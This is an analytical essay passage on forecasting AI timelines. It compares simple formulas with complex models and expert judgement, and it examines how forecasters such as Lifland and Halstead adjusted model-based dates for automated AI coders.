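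Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. In one of his examples, judges predicted graduate students' grades from ten facts about each student, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Researchers then found the weighted sum of those facts that best imitated each judge's predictions. These formulas averaged 0.50, and each one beat the judge it imitated because it applied the judge's views the same way every time. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60.

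This seems encouraging for someone who writes down personal beliefs and lets a computer combine them, since Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. But moderately wrong weights in a weighted sum change the ranking of students very little. Models of AI's future extend curves, and making each doubling 10% shorter than the last can halve a long wait. The researchers also had hundreds of real outcomes to check against, while nobody has yet seen an Automated Coder arrive.

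Green and Armstrong (2015) asked whether complicated forecasting methods beat simple ones, counting a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand how it works. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised the error by 27% on average, and none of the 32 found that it improved accuracy on balance. Both authors had long argued for simple methods. A complex method did better in the M5 competition of 2020, in which teams forecast more than 42,000 series of Walmart sales. The winner used machine learning, and its error was more than 20% lower than the best standard method's.

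Complicated methods probably won there because they had thousands of related series to learn from. AI forecasters have only a few short series, so Green and Armstrong's result is more relevant. For predicting dates, it favours Kwa's model, which has eight inputs, over the AI Futures Model, which has 33. Nardo credits the best forecasts of AI's abilities to people who extended straight lines on logarithmic graphs even when the results sounded like science fiction. Todd notes that it would have been about right recently to use an even simpler rule and assume that whatever company leaders expected within six months would take 6 to 18.

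### Adjusting a model's answer

Most AI modellers, like many businesses, adjust their model's output to allow for what the model leaves out before presenting it as their own forecast. Armstrong and Collopy's *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* reviewed 47 studies of combining statistics with judgement. Judgement generally helped when the experts knew the subject and the data had strong trends, and did harm when it was biased or applied without a fixed procedure.

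Fildes and Goodwin studied forecasting at four companies in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007). In 2009 they and two colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 sales forecasts that companies had adjusted by hand. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large changes helped more, probably because staff made them when they knew something specific, such as a planned promotion. Small changes often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

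Meehl argued that specific knowledge should sometimes override a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Some of Lifland's adjustments also draw on specific knowledge that the model lacks. In January 2026 he put his median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. He put his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because of shortages of training data. Together these changes cut the gap between the two medians from about five and a half years to two and a half.

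His other, much vaguer reason for the later date was that the model probably contained mistakes he didn't know about. He had given the same reason in April 2025, when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for the Superhuman Coder and his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate and that he was glad he had made the change, according to Lifland and colleagues. By then people had found several errors in the old model, and fixing them had moved its date later, as he had expected.

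That verdict lasted less than three months. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027. Such an AI could presumably also do the researchers' coding, so if they are right, December 2028 and 2030 were both too late. The uncorrected model would then have been closer, though partly by luck, because its bugs offset some other fault. None of these dates has been tested yet, and the November forecast could be wrong too.

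Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything has changed several times, and models were among the reasons each time.

| Date | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI scored higher on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The model's two methods gave 2027 and 2028 for the Superhuman Coder |
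| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

If the group's November forecasts are right, the faulty model moved him in the right direction and the better one moved him back. Kokotajlo overruled his intuition in December 2025 to follow the corrected model, but has since returned to dates nearer his original view. Two cases can't show whether judgement or the model deserves more trust, especially as both forecasters were reacting to the same evidence.

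Unknown mistakes in a model can go either way, so moving a date later for unknown reasons makes sense only if models are usually too early. The errors found in 2025 had mostly made the model's forecast too early, but the fault that METR's assessment exposed had made it too late, and Todd found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. A forecaster who distrusts a model without knowing which way it errs should widen the distribution in both directions and leave the median alone.

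Halstead's August adjustment partly did this. He lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and widening a distribution whose median falls before that date also lowers the chance. But he also listed unknown factors as a reason to move the median later. His Brier score for that date will be 0.16 if the Automated Coder arrives by then and 0.36 if it doesn't, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for the model. The change improves his expected score only if the true chance was below 65%, and the group's November forecast implies that it was higher.

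Because the group publishes both the model's output and the adjusted forecast, anyone can score them separately. Companies score forecasts this way to find out whether their staff's adjustments are worth the effort.

### Uses that don't depend on the date

A model can be useful even if the date it forecasts is wrong. The AI Futures Project compares its scenario to war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare an army without predicting how the war would go. But armies play such games many times with different outcomes, whereas most readers know only one AI scenario. The project ran a contest to encourage other scenarios, and titotal entered a story called "Slopworld" but said it was not a forecast.

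Models also make it easier to find out why two people disagree. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. Looking at the details, he found that Sanders's median estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 needs. The two could then argue about that number. If Sanders had published only a date, Kokotajlo would have had to guess where they differed.

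A formula can also expose a mistake in its user's thinking. Tadepalli at first explained METR's findings about Anthropic by putting a 7x speed-up of researchers into Greenblatt's formula, which gave 1.6x faster progress overall. He withdrew that explanation after running the formula in reverse, which implied that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best AI models. The speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey gives an overall gain of only 1.10x to 1.12x. He thinks the true gain is a little higher.

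Writing down probabilities in advance also shows forecasters how surprised they should be. The group could tell that METR's result was a serious problem for its model because the model had assigned it a probability. Someone who had only said "around 2030" could easily have decided that the result fit that forecast. But a precise distribution also makes it easy to dismiss reports that don't fit, so a model may have made some people slower to believe what the companies were saying about their internal progress.
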